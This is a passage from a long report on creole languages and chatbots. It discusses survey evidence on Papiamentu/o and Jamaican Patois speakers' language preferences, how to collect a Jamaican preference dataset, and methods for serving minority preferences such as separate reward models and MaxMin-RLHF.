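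The topic may not explain the rise either, because the food conversation always came second. By then the students had spent five minutes with a chatbot that was supposed to reply in whatever language they used, and some may have grown bolder about switching. Bush and colleagues also tested 20 international students at a medical school in Curaçao, all with GPT-5.5. English fell from 99 to 87 per cent of their messages, replaced mostly by languages such as Urdu, Punjabi and Spanish. The cause was therefore not specific to creole speakers, but these students had the conversations in the same order, so their results can't separate the effect of topic from that of order.

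About half the students never switched languages within a conversation. Those who did usually switched between messages. Only 13 of the 479 messages mixed languages (1.6 to 3.2 per cent, depending on the group and topic), and 12 of the 13 included English. In one mixed message, a student wrote in Papiamentu about wanting to become a teacher and perhaps a school head, then switched to Dutch for "policy/education inspection".

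Typed messages averaged 6 to 11 words, which left little room for mixing. The low rate of mixing is also weak evidence about Jamaica, where mixed sentences are harder to identify.

The study has other limits. All the participants were students, who probably know more English than most islanders. Of the 64 people who began the first conversation, 22 did not finish the study, and they may have differed from those who did. People may also write differently when they are alone with a problem of their own than in a five-minute conversation about fish with a researcher's chatbot.

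### A free choice or an adaptation

When asked which language they mainly used in different settings, 74 per cent of the students named Papiamentu/o for family and 83 per cent for friends. Dutch was the most common answer for university, at 60 per cent. English was the most common answer only for AI, at 67 per cent.

The students may simply prefer English. People who speak several languages often use different ones for different parts of life, and English could be these students' language for computers, as Dutch is for lectures. If so, they would keep writing in English even to a chatbot with perfect Papiamentu/o. The position of Dutch gives this explanation some support, since models handle Dutch well enough, though not as well as English, that a student who only wanted a competent answer could use it.

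Alternatively, the students may have adapted to the chatbot. It started the conversation in English, and people tend to follow the language of whoever they are talking to. The students may also have learned from experience that English gets better answers. Bush and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Choi, Lee and Lee in which multilingual users avoided languages they did not expect a conversational system to handle.

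In the Caribbean sample, students who rated themselves more familiar with AI switched less. Each additional point on the five-point scale was associated with 1.26 fewer switches, but the analysis included only 35 students, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.23 to 2.29. Experience with chatbots may have taught these students to stay in English, or students who are comfortable in English may use chatbots more.

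One item on the questionnaire asked how often students switch languages because they believe the chatbot performs better in certain ones. The paper reports only the average of that answer and six others, so publishing the answers to this item separately would be an easy way to learn more about why students switch.

Whether developers should improve their chatbots' Papiamentu/o depends on why students use English. If students freely choose English, they lose little when a developer neglects Papiamentu/o. But if they use English because chatbots handle Papiamentu/o poorly, a developer who counts messages by language will underestimate the demand for Papiamentu/o and won't improve it, so people will still have a reason to avoid using it.

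Bush and colleagues recommend varying the opening language. That would show whether students use the language the chatbot opens in, but not whether they avoid Papiamentu/o because they expect poor answers. Testing that would also require varying the quality of the replies. Researchers could randomly assign half the students a chatbot that opens in Papiamentu/o. In a separate random assignment, half would get a chatbot with fluent Papiamentu/o, if necessary by having a local speaker correct each reply before the student sees it. Researchers would alternate the order of the topics, and hold several sessions to give students time to learn how good the chatbot was.

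| Why students use English | Effect of opening in Papiamentu/o | Effect of fluent replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They prefer it with computers | Little change | Little change |
| They follow the chatbot's lead | More Papiamentu/o from the start | Little change |
| They expect poor answers otherwise | Little change | More Papiamentu/o over the sessions |

More than one explanation may be true, in which case both changes would have an effect. Suppose 40 per cent of students used Papiamentu/o with one version and 60 per cent with the other. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 95 students per version. They could test both the opening and the quality with the same 190 students, a manageable number but over four times the original sample.

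### Which tools creole speakers ask for

*What a Creole Wants, What a Creole Needs* (Lent, Ogueji and colleagues, 2022) combines conversations with experts and a survey of 37 creole speakers from the Caribbean, Africa, the Pacific and elsewhere, recruited on Twitter and Reddit. Of these, 35 answered in English and two in French, so someone who speaks only Haitian Creole could not have taken part, though such a person might need the technology most. The survey came out some months before ChatGPT, so it covered texting, email and home assistants but not chatbots like today's.

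Respondents were asked whether a community wanted language technology, and their answers ranged from "Yes!" to "Why would you waste time doing that?!" Speech tools were the most popular, which makes sense for languages that people mostly speak rather than write. Some respondents also wanted better search and translation. A common complaint was that autocorrect set to English or French keeps changing creole words as people type.

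Creole speakers disagreed even about whether they wanted a spellchecker. Haitian Creole speakers mostly welcomed one, but Nigerian Pidgin speakers did not, because they value the freedom to write the language in their own way. Hawaiian Pidgin speakers, nearly all of whom are fluent in English, struggled to think of a use for separate creole tools. They would rather have an English navigation assistant that understands their accent and can pronounce local street names.

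Lent and colleagues attribute these differences to three properties of a community: how many languages its members use, how well they know the prestigious language, and how far society accepts the creole. Most Haitians don't speak French, so they want technology in Creole for everyday life. Most Papiamentu/o speakers know other languages well, but they are still likely to welcome tools in the creole because it is official and widely accepted. Singlish is less accepted, so informal uses such as casual conversation are more relevant.

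The explanation is plausible, but the 37 people were spread over so many creoles that each language had a few at most. The team placed six creoles on its scheme, but not Jamaican. Jamaican is also hard to place, because Jamaicans differ greatly in how well they know English and in which settings they accept Patois.

### What Jamaicans tell interviewers

The Jamaican Language Unit at the University of the West Indies in Kingston surveyed 1,000 people in 2005. About 100 staff and students stopped them in markets and shopping areas across the island over one weekend, according to the unit's *Previous Surveys*. In the unit's *Results Language Attitude Survey of Jamaica*, 68.5 per cent wanted Patois to be an official language alongside English, but 57 per cent thought English speakers were more intelligent. At least a quarter of the sample must have held both views, unless the two figures come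 from different respondents.

Someone who holds both might support Patois in schools and still take offence at a chatbot that answers in it, since the reply could imply that they can't manage English. But in the same survey, about 40 per cent saw Patois speakers as friendlier, which might make a reply in Patois welcome in a casual chat.

Later surveys asked about particular settings. Walters (2023), in *We want justice*, reports several, each with about 900 respondents:

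| Question | Year | Yes | No |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Should Patois be used in parliamentary budget debates? | 2016 | 62.4% | 32.7% |
| Should the government provide documents in Patois, if there were a proper way to write it? | 2016 | 55.7% | 44.0% |
| Should broadcasters use Patois on television and radio? | 2017 | 58.0% | 33.4% |
| Should the government information service use Patois to say what is happening in the country? | 2017 | 72.4% | 26.7% |

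None of these questions mentions a chatbot. The question about documents is probably the closest, because a chatbot also produces text, and that question drew the most opposition. Some of the opposition may be to reading Patois rather than to the language itself. Many Jamaicans have never learned a standard spelling of Patois, so they could prefer to hear it and read English.

Stated support may also overstate what people would do. In three of the surveys, between 54 and 71 per cent said they were willing to sign a petition against language discrimination. But an online petition for official status, launched by the Jamaican Language Unit in 2019, did not reach the 15,000 signatures needed for a government response. Walters blames poor internet access and a confirmation email that many signatories ignored. Those may be the reasons, but it is also easier to agree with an interviewer from a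 unit that promotes Patois than to act on one's own.

Developers should also be careful with what people report about their English. In 2005, 79 per cent of respondents called themselves bilingual and only 10.5 per cent said they spoke Patois alone. When the Unit assessed people's competence, 46.4 per cent could use both languages, 36.5 per cent only Patois and 17.1 per cent only English. If a chatbot asked its Jamaican users whether English was all right, many might say yes and then misunderstand its replies.

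Jamaicans also have reason to expect worse service in Patois. In an earlier study of 16 public agencies, Walters found that callers who used Patois were twice as likely to receive negative treatment. Staff were more often impolite, and some of the information they gave was inadequate or wrong. A Jamaican who has been treated this way might write to a chatbot in English without ever having tried Patois with it, whereas the students in Curaçao may have formed the same habit by using machines.

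### Patois in Parliament

The argument after Burchell's speech in May 2026 shows how Jamaicans can value Patois and still disagree about where to use it. After the Speaker stopped her, someone in the chamber called out "broken English", according to the Guardian report quoted by Language Log. Irie FM's *Tension in Gordon House after MP Burchell’s Patois address sparks language debate* reported that government members backed the Speaker for enforcing the rule. Some critics on social media dismissed the speech as "gutter politics".

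Others objected to how Burchell had raised the matter. One reader in The Gleaner's *Readers’ Reactions* (2026) argued that introducing a motion to debate the restriction would have been more principled. Another found it ironic that the Speaker had corrected Burchell partly in Patois, saying "Shi kno betta". The Gleaner's editorial supported official recognition of Patois and urged Burchell to table a motion and seek support from both parties. A letter in The Gleaner's *It is time for official recognition of Patois* (2026) agreed with that course.

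Few of these people argued for Patois instead of English. Burchell herself writes that English has a place in Jamaica and that children must continue to master it. The dispute was about whether Patois also belongs in a formal setting. The 2016 survey suggests about a third of Jamaicans would say it does not, at least for budget debates.

People don't use chatbots in one fixed setting, so even those who agree that Patois is a full language could want different languages for different requests.

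### Understanding a creole and replying in it

Whether a chatbot should understand Patois is a separate matter from whether it should write it. The clearest evidence comes from speakers of a comparable group of varieties. Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?*, surveyed 327 speakers of German dialects and related regional languages. Most of them also know standard German. The table shows how many would find each tool useful:

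| Tool | If it understood the dialect | If it answered in the dialect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voice assistant, such as Siri or Alexa | 71% | 48% |
| Chatbot | 52% | 34% |

Several respondents worried that a program would get their local dialect wrong. People who wanted a standard spelling were more open to tools that write dialect, which suggests the lack of an accepted spelling could reduce demand for written Patois.

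The respondents were volunteers, and about a third were active in preserving their dialect. Excluding these activists hardly changed the ranking of the tools. Speakers of Low German, which is officially recognized as a language, were keener on chatbots that answer in their own variety than other dialect speakers in Germany and Austria were. By analogy, Papiamentu/o speakers may want replies in their language more than bilingual Jamaicans do.

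The German figures are a poor guide for people who know only a creole. For most Haitians, and for the third of Jamaicans who showed competence only in Patois, a reply in French or English could be useless even if the chatbot understood the question. Some may also read little and need a spoken reply.

In a conversation from Aruba and Curaçao, a student wrote in Papiamentu about liking hot dogs and *pastechi*, a filled pastry, with cheese. The chatbot evidently understood, because it asked a sensible follow-up question about whether the student made or bought it, but it asked in Spanish. The student then told it, in English, to speak Papiamentu. A test of comprehension alone would not have detected the chatbot's failure to reply in Papiamentu.

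According to Bush and colleagues' summary of a study by Choi, Lee and Lee, participants cared more about whether a system understood messages that mixed languages than about whether it mixed them in its replies. They also wanted to know which languages it could handle. Telling users this at the start would help those who avoid a creole only because they assume the chatbot can't read it.

Nearly everyone should welcome chatbots that understand creole better. Even a Jamaican who wants only English in Parliament loses nothing if a chatbot can read Patois. Replying in creole is riskier, because a poor imitation can insult the person it is meant to welcome, as Fleisig and colleagues' ratings of GPT-3.5's imitations suggest.

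Replying in the language of the latest message, as the chatbot in Curaçao and Aruba was supposed to do, is a reasonable default, and at least lets users switch languages during a conversation. But it gives English to people who write in English only because they expect the chatbot's Patois to be bad. It also gives Patois to someone who describes a problem in Patois because it comes naturally but needs a formal letter in English. A chatbot could choose a document's language based on its purpose, ask when the purpose is unclear, and let the user change the language of any reply.

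Having the model restate a message tests only whether it understood the message. To learn which language variety speakers want in replies, developers can show them equally accurate answers in Patois, an intermediate variety and English, and ask which they would want for each request.

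## Collecting preferences from a creole-speaking community

A developer who wanted a chatbot to follow Jamaican preferences would first have to collect them, because existing datasets contain almost none. Nobody appears to have published a preference dataset in a Caribbean creole. The evidence on how to build one comes from Jamaican language surveys, a project with a comparable language variety in Australia, and a recent simulation.

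### Island or diaspora, speakers or citizens

Jamaicans abroad are easier to recruit than those at home, since the websites that pay people to rate chatbots often don't operate on the island. They also have a fair claim to be included, because many speak Patois with their families and use the same chatbots. But someone who left Kingston thirty years ago may not know how its schools and landlords work now, and a lot of everyday advice depends on that knowledge.

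Citizens and speakers are also different populations. Jamaicans who know only English have a stake in how a chatbot describes Jamaican politics but can't easily judge whether a reply in Patois sounds mocking. A Haitian who has settled in Miami can judge the Creole in a reply but may not know whether its advice would work in Cap-Haïtien. It seems best to ask speakers about the language and residents about advice on local life.

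Among residents, educated bilinguals are the easiest to reach. They can compare replies in both languages, and they may well make up most of today's chatbot users. They also lose least when a chatbot handles Patois badly. Online recruitment would favour them further. UNESCO's assessment of Jamaica's readiness for AI identified high data costs and gaps in access for rural people and between men and women, according to Irie FM's *Frequent power outages and high data costs identified as gaps* (2026).

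Researchers can recruit people face to face, as the Jamaican Language Unit did in markets and shopping areas for its 2005 survey. This method misses people who rarely go out, but it can include people who speak only Patois and have never rated anything online.

### How many people to ask

The usual formula for the size of a random sample is:

n = z² × p(1 − p) / e²

Here e is the margin of error, z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, and p is the share of people who give a particular answer. Researchers don't know p in advance, so they use 0.5, which gives the largest sample size. For a margin of five points, n = 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.0025, or about 385 people.

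That is enough for a single figure about all Jamaicans. The table shows the effect of dividing the same 385 people by the language skills the Unit found in 2005.

| Could use | Share | People in a sample of 385 | Margin of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both languages | 46.4% | 179 | ±7.3 points |
| Patois only | 36.5% | 140 | ±8.3 points |
| English only | 17.1% | 66 | ±12.1 points |

To estimate the preferences of each of the three groups with a margin of error of five percentage points, the researchers would need 385 people per group, or 1,155 in all. Splitting each group into island and diaspora would double the total to 2,310. Even then, the difference between two groups of 385 would have a margin of error of about seven points, so researchers could easily mistake a six-point gap due to chance for a real difference.

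A survey of a small island needs almost as many respondents as a survey of a much larger population. For a population of 25,000, roughly that of Bonaire, the formula still gives 379 after correcting for small populations.

Asking fewer people more questions is cheaper, but the answers of one person tend to resemble each other. If each person gives m answers with a correlation of r between them, the effective sample is:

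effective sample = number of answers / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If 39 people each choose ten times between a reply in Patois and one in English, and the correlation r between answers from the same person is 0.3, their 390 answers give about as much information as 105 independent ones. The margin of error is then 9.5 percentage points, instead of the five it would be if all 390 answers were independent.

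None of these margins of error accounts for a badly chosen sample. Researchers who surveyed 385 university students could estimate students' preferences to within five percentage points, but they couldn't be certain what anyone else prefers.

### Speech, spelling and register

A project also needs requests for the chatbot to answer. Translating an existing English set is quick and allows comparison with other countries, but Lent and colleagues warn that it brings in subjects such as American football and Thanksgiving. Requests written by Jamaicans would be about Jamaican life, and adding a small translated set would still allow comparison.

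Recording speech would let people who seldom write Patois take part. It costs more than collecting text because someone has to transcribe the recordings, and a voice can identify a person in a small community. The most detailed account of how to record such speech is *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (Hutchinson, Rodríguez Louro et al., 2025), which describes a project by Google and the University of Western Australia. Aboriginal English is comparable to Jamaican in that it ranges from forms close to the standard to forms that most standard speakers can't understand.

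The project lets people record at home instead of in a university or corporate office. An Indigenous-owned company designed the prompts with advice from an Indigenous committee. Hutchinson and colleagues warn that if the process doesn't feel safe, speakers may switch to standard Australian English, and the recordings would then lack the variety the project needs.

The Australian team also reports that Indigenous Australians sometimes say yes to a direct question they have not fully understood. Jamaicans may not do the same, but collecting preferences relies almost entirely on direct questions, so the risk is worth checking. Researchers could show some pairs of replies twice in opposite orders and ask people to explain a few choices. Instead of direct questions, the Australian team prefers yarning, a form of group storytelling and conversation. This would be good for finding out what people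 care about, but participants can persuade one another, so their answers should not be counted as independent.

Using one agreed spelling would make the data more consistent, but it would misrepresent how Jamaicans type, and reaching agreement can be slow. *Not always about you* (Liu, Richardson and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical community whose few fluent speakers have inherited eight spelling systems from linguists and anthropologists and must deliberate at length before choosing one. Jamaican researchers could avoid that delay by keeping each message as typed and adding a second copy in a phonemic spelling. Hutchinson and colleagues plan a similar approach to scoring, using a list of spellings that the community accepts as equivalent.

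Raters may reject good Patois in the chatbot's replies because the spelling looks strange to them. Researchers could vary the spelling at random and measure its effect. For Papiamentu/o, they should use each island's official spelling so that Arubans aren't judging replies written in Curaçao's.

Lent and colleagues also caution against limiting creole speakers to one register, meaning the style a person uses in a particular setting. Letting participants move along the continuum and mix languages respects how they communicate, but it makes the languages harder to compare. If people joke in Patois and ask about leases in English, differences between the Patois and English requests will largely reflect the kind of request rather than the language. For part of the dataset, each participant should therefore write the same request in both varieties. Interviewers should also choose their opening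 language at random.

### Disliking the wording or disliking the advice

Suppose a tenant in Montego Bay asks a language model what to do about a landlord who won't return a deposit. One reply gives sound advice in clumsy Patois, and the other gives weak advice in fluent English. A rater who picks the English reply may prefer its advice, its language or both.

The Bradley-Terry formula merges the two reasons into a single score. Suppose sound advice adds 1 point more than weak advice, and clumsy Patois takes away 1.2. If the reply with the better advice is the one in clumsy Patois, it scores 0.2 points lower than the other, and the formula predicts that 45 per cent of raters will choose it. A reward model trained on this pair alone could learn to score the better advice slightly lower.

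Researchers can separate the effects by having someone write both pieces of advice in both languages. With the same assumed values, the formula predicts:

| First reply | Second reply | Choose the first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sound advice, clumsy Patois | Weak advice, English | 45% |
| Sound advice, English | Weak advice, English | 73% |
| Sound advice, Patois | Weak advice, Patois | 73% |
| Sound advice, clumsy Patois | Sound advice, English | 23% |

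The two middle rows show that raters prefer the sound advice in either language, and the last row shows how much they dislike the wording. If the middle rows differed in a real experiment, the language would be changing how people judge the advice itself, and no single penalty for wording could correct the scores.

Adding a fluent Patois version would show whether raters object to clumsy writing or to the use of Patois. If they accept the fluent version but reject the clumsy one, the chatbot needs to write better Patois. If they reject both for a letter to a landlord, it should write such letters in English.

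Writing every version by hand is expensive. A cheaper method is to ask raters to rate the advice and the language separately. They may not keep the two apart, though, because people, like models, judge speakers by their dialect. A sensible compromise would be to collect separate ratings for every request and check them by writing the full set of versions for perhaps a tenth of the requests.

### When the community disagrees

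Even careful collection will not produce a single Jamaican preference. In the Jamaican Language Unit's 2016 survey, for example, 56 percent of respondents favoured government documents in Patois and 44 percent opposed them. A random sample of about 900 people has a margin of error of about three points, so both groups are large. A dataset that stored only the majority answer would record support for the policy as the Jamaican preference and discard the objections of more than two in five respondents.

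Recording each respondent's language skills alongside their answer would be more informative. Opposition from people who read English easily means something different from opposition from people who can't, because only the second group would be giving up documents they need. If the vote had gone the other way, the third of Jamaicans who showed competence only in Patois would still have needed tax notices they could understand.

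Most respondents in the 2005 survey believed that English speakers are more intelligent, which is a harder case. If raters with that belief compare assessments of two job applicants, they may prefer the one that marks down the Patois speaker. A reward model trained faithfully on their choices would learn to mark down a large minority of the country. Similarly, a majority of raters might prefer a reply that tells a gay teenager to be ashamed.

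One response is to let the majority decide, on the grounds that overruling it would replace Jamaican values with a foreign company's. This concern is serious because the dataset is meant to correct foreign judgments, but the people the majority disadvantages are also Jamaican. Another response is to guarantee certain rights before anyone votes. Jamaica's constitution offers an incomplete starting point. Its Charter of Fundamental Rights and Freedoms prohibits discrimination on grounds that include race, social class and religion, but not language or sexual orientation.

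It seems reasonable to follow the majority, or each user, on matters such as tone and etiquette, and to require equal treatment wherever a reply affects someone's safety, livelihood or access to a service. Developers could keep the prejudiced answers as data on what people believe without training a chatbot to act on them. Some cases would fall between these categories, and a local body that includes members of the affected minority would have more authority to settle them than an engineer in California.

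### Choosing whom to ask next

Even a well-funded project can't ask every participant to compare every pair of replies. With 1,000 people and 50 pairs, a full set would be 50,000 comparisons, and the budget may cover a fifth of them. A language model can predict the rest from people's profiles, but its predictions will be more accurate for some people than for others.

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, offer a method for spending such a budget. They first give each person a score, U, for how well the dataset represents them. It is 1 minus the average squared error of the model's guesses, and a question the person has actually answered counts as having no error. The value of asking one more question is then approximately proportional to:

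expected error × weight × (U + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

A project can use the weight to prioritize a chosen group. The number ρ (rho) sets how much extra attention badly represented people get. At ρ = 1 they get no extra attention, and lower values give them more.

Suppose a bilingual teacher in Kingston has a U of 0.9 and a farmer who speaks only Patois has a U of 0.7. At ρ = −5, a question with the same expected error is worth (1.4 / 1.2)⁶, or about 2.5, times as much when the farmer answers it. Doubling the weight of Patois-only speakers raises this to about five times as much. As the farmer answers more questions, the farmer's U rises and the advantage shrinks.

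The method has to estimate the error before anyone has answered. It compares the guess of the model in training, p, with the average guess of several other models, μ (mu):

expected error = μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p²

Suppose the first model gives a 90 per cent probability that the farmer prefers an English reply, and the other models average 40 per cent. If the others' average is taken as correct, the first model's expected squared error is 0.49, and the question gets high priority. If the others also average 90 per cent, the error falls to 0.09 and the question gets low priority, even if all the models are wrong. This is a risk for creole speakers because models trained on the same English web pages about Jamaicans may share mistakes. A Jamaican project should therefore choose some of its questions at random.

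Ding and colleagues tested the method on existing datasets by hiding the recorded answers and then revealing 20 per cent of them. The table shows average scores, out of 100, for a set of invented people from Africa. The priority group was a tenth of these people, chosen at random.

| How the 20 per cent was chosen | Everyone | Worst-represented tenth | Priority group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No answers revealed | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
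| At random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| New method, equal weights, ρ = 1 | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| New method, priority group doubled, ρ = −5 | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Doubling the weight helped the priority group by four points and hurt everyone else only slightly. Doubling it while leaving ρ at 1 gave the group more than a third of the budget and hurt the others more.

The team then trained a small language model on the mixture of real and guessed answers. On average it achieved 75 to 86 per cent of the improvement that training on real answers alone would have brought, but its absolute gains over the best rival method were under a point. In a small test, thirteen people ranked replies by how well they suited the invented users. They ranked this model's replies well above those from a model trained with randomly chosen answers.

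The study used synthetic preferences from simulated people, none of whom was a creole speaker, so it supports the arithmetic more than any claim about Jamaica. The method also only distributes questions among people a project can already reach, so it can't help the project find the farmer.

### Voting on principles

People who compare pairs of replies express their preferences one case at a time. A community could instead choose the principles that a model uses to judge replies during training. Anthropic calls its list of such principles a constitution. In 2023, it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, on a version written by the public, in a project called Collective Constitutional AI.

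About 1,000 American adults took part, meant to reflect the country's mix of age, gender, income and region. They used Polis, an online platform, to vote on short statements about how an AI should behave and to add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted, and the organisers looked for statements that both groups supported. Statements that ranked the common good against individual liberty did not get support from both groups.

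Polis measures such support by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement, with a small adjustment when votes are few. Suppose one group has 900 people and the other 100:

| Statement | Large group agrees | Small group agrees | Overall | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90% | 30% | 84% | 0.27 |
| B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

A simple vote favours statement A, and the product favours B. Using the product protects a minority only if its members vote differently enough for the software to detect them as a group. If Patois-only speakers disagreed with other Jamaicans on just a few statements about language, the software might never detect them as a group.

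About half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. Anthropic trained one small model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public constitution showed less social bias on a standard test.

A Jamaican version should let participants hear the statements and record their own in Patois. The statements would also need to be specific. Nearly everyone will agree that a chatbot should be respectful, but people disagree about whether answering a formal question in Patois is respectful. Polis does not let participants reply to one another. A meeting in a parish hall would let people argue and change their minds, although far fewer could attend.

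### Who would decide in Jamaica

A government body could in principle organise the collection of preferences. Jamaica's Office of the Prime Minister set up the National Artificial Intelligence Task Force in August 2023, and the task force delivered policy recommendations in September 2024. ICT Pulse's *Delving into the policy recommendations for AI in Jamaica with Christopher Reckord* (2025) lists the nine policy areas of the recommendations. They include public awareness and ethics, either of which could cover creole, but none of the headings mentions language.

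Public consultation has been slow to start. In August 2026 Reckord, who chairs the task force, said a consultation website would open by September 11 (Jamaica Gleaner, *New AI platform launches as Ja prepares public debate on AI rules*, 2026). In mid-October Reckord said consultations would begin within a month (Jamaica Gleaner, *AI creating workforce and ‘businesses of one’*, 2026). A brief search found no report that they had begun by early December.

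The Jamaica Gleaner's editorial *AI debate, transparency* (2026) called for public hearings and for a parliamentary committee to take written or oral submissions. Oral submissions would help people who don't write English, provided the committee accepted them in Patois. According to the Gleaner's *AI plans under scrutiny* (2026), the information minister has also promised to consult communities, but about possible AI infrastructure. Consultation on matters such as a data centre's water use would not give people a say in how a chatbot answers.

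The Caribbean Telecommunications Union's Caribbean AI Task Force published *Toward Harmonized AI Policies and Recommendations for the Caribbean* in July 2026. It had more than 35 nominated members from governments, companies, universities and civil society. These experts can draft policy, but they are not a sample of creole speakers.

Locally built systems do not necessarily reflect local preferences. OpenJM, a Jamaican AI platform launched in 2026, adapts publicly available technology for Jamaican users. Its founder, Anu El, promotes it as a way to keep Jamaican data from going overseas, but concedes that it has no special access to local information: "Whatever Google finds is what OpenJM will find." The underlying model presumably also retains whatever preferences its original developers trained into it. UTech AI Lab Tools, another local platform, uses research models for processing Patois.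 The Gleaner's October article lists both among the 20 most-used AI tools in Jamaica, which indicates demand but does not show whose preferences they follow.

Company programmes have so far offered Jamaicans a chance to build with a model rather than shape it. The Caribbean's first Claude Community Impact Lab was due to open Tech Beach Retreat, a technology conference in Hanover, Jamaica, on December 2 to 5, 2026. The Jamaica Gleaner's *Jamaica to host landmark Caribbean AI lab* (2026) reports that Justin Elliott, a Jamaican volunteer, leads the lab and that participants were to create open-source tools for civic groups. Each would receive US$100 of credit for Anthropic's models. The announcement invited Jamaicans from Miami, New York, Toronto, London and Atlanta as well as people from the region.

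*Tech Beach Retreat spotlights push for Caribbean's Claude Impact Lab* (Lewis, 2026) reported organisers' claim that the lab would help Caribbean people move from spectators to creators. This was a hope expressed by its promoters, and no results had appeared by December 5. *Tech Beach marks 10 years with biggest ever staging* (Jamaica Observer, 2026) put attendance at the whole conference at about 400. Although that is close to the 385 in the formula, people who attend a technology conference at a resort are not a random sample of Jamaicans.

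A company that funded a preference dataset would probably want to set its purpose. In the Australian project, Indigenous partners help design the prompts, transcription rules and data collection, but Google funds the work and chose the goal of better speech recognition. Liu and colleagues imagine a company that offers to build a language-learning app if a community makes its recordings public or hands over ownership. In their example, a community with millions of speakers accepts, while a small one with bad memories of outsiders refuses.

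Releasing a Jamaican dataset openly would let any developer use it, including those who would never pay for one. But an advertiser could also use it to train a bot to imitate Patois, and in a small district, a participant's age, job and opinions could reveal who they are. A local trust could instead hold the full records, publish only the parts that identify nobody, and license the rest for purposes participants had approved. Developers might ignore a dataset with such conditions, so the trust would have to decide how much control to give up in exchange for influence over the chatbots Jamaicans already use.

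## Methods for serving more than one set of preferences

Even carefully collected preferences may have almost no effect on a chatbot if the developer pools them with a much larger dataset to train a single reward model.

Suppose a user asks how to tell an elderly aunt that they can't lend her money. Reply x suggests a short, direct message. Reply y suggests visiting her and offering some smaller help. In this invented example, a creole-speaking community chooses x over y only 30 per cent of the time, while everyone else (the majority) chooses x 80 per cent of the time. The community supplies 2 per cent of the comparisons, so the share for x in the pooled data is:

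0.98 × 80% + 0.02 × 30% = 79%

The table shows how the Bradley-Terry gap, the score of x minus the score of y, depends on how much of the data comes from the community.

| Community's share of the data | Choices for x | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 80% | +1.39 |
| 2% | 79% | +1.32 |
| 20% | 70% | +0.85 |
| 60% | 50% | 0 |
| 100% | 30% | −0.85 |

The community would have to supply more than 60 per cent of the data to put y ahead, because its members agree with each other less than members of the majority do.

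In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove that a pooled reward model fits this kind of weighted average. They also trained reward models on the choices of two groups of users simulated by GPT-4. When the groups were the same size, the reward model predicted 67 per cent of the first group's choices correctly and 70 per cent of the second's. When the first group was ten times larger, the figures were 72 per cent and 42 per cent, which is worse than guessing for the smaller group.

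A chatbot trained on the pooled scores can be even more one-sided than the data. If it was equally likely to give either reply before this training, the ideal result afterwards is:

P(x) / P(y) = e^(gap / β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original chatbot. At β = 1, the chatbot gives x 79 per cent of the time, as in the data. At β = 0.1, the odds in favour of x are more than 500,000 to one, so almost nobody would see y, even among the fifth of the majority who prefer it.

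Pooling preferences is a way of counting votes, even if the developer doesn't think of it that way. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) cites a proof that standard preference training follows the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others.

### Three kinds of pluralism

There are several things a developer could want instead. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three:

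| Aim | What the model does | The aunt question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overton pluralism | Presents all the reasonable answers | Describes both x and y |
| Steerable pluralism | Answers faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies | Suggests y when asked for the community's view |
| Distributional pluralism | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population does | Suggests x 79% of the time for everyone in the data, or 30% for the community |

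Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable. To decide which answers are reasonable, Sorensen and colleagues suggest polling people and setting a minimum level of support. Reply y has 21 per cent of the pooled choices, so it would pass a threshold of 20 per cent. But a view held only by the community could have at most 2 per cent support, so it would fail almost any threshold unless the developer also polled the community separately.

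Distributional pluralism, in which a model gives each answer as often as the population does, is useful for simulating a survey but less useful for giving advice. A person who asks a single question about their aunt would get one of those answers at random. Sorensen and colleagues also point out that a model matching a population would repeat the population's harmful opinions as often as people hold them.

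Anyone who claims to have achieved any of these aims also has to specify whose judgments count. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) surveys 70 works published up to October 2026 and shows how a good overall result can hide a bad result for one group. In the aunt example, a model that suggested x to everyone 79 per cent of the time would match the whole population perfectly but be 49 percentage points off for the community.

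Only 29 of the 70 works specified both an aim and a real group of people to compare the model with. The table shows what they covered, with some works counted more than once.

| Aim | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

None of these works checked whether a model covers the range of views within a particular country or subgroup. A developer who wanted a chatbot to present the range of Jamaican opinion would therefore have no established test for this.

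### A reward model for each group

If the developer knows who made each comparison, the simplest alternative to pooling is to train a separate reward model on each group's choices. The community's model would then put y ahead by 0.85, but there would be little data to train it on. In a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, the community's 2 per cent is only 200, spread over many subjects.

When a dataset doesn't record group membership, Chakraborty and colleagues infer it from the choices themselves:

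1. Start with one reward model for each group thought to exist.
2. Assign each person to the model that makes that person's choices most probable.
3. Retrain each model on the people assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments stop changing.

This method sorted all 60 simulated users correctly after four rounds when they were split evenly between two groups. A group that makes up 2 per cent of the population is much harder to find. Suppose 10,000 people each make ten comparisons like the aunt question, and the two reward models already match the two groups. The method would assign anyone who chose y at least five times to the community, which would include about 190 of the 200 community members but also about 320 of the 9,800 other people.

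Most people in the supposed community group would therefore be outsiders who share some of the community's tastes. This may be acceptable if the developer only wants to serve people who like replies such as y, but it would be wrong to present the resulting reward model as the community's view.

### Training for the worst-served group

Even with separate reward models, the developer may still want a single chatbot. MaxMin-RLHF, Chakraborty and colleagues' method, tries to make the lowest group score as high as possible:

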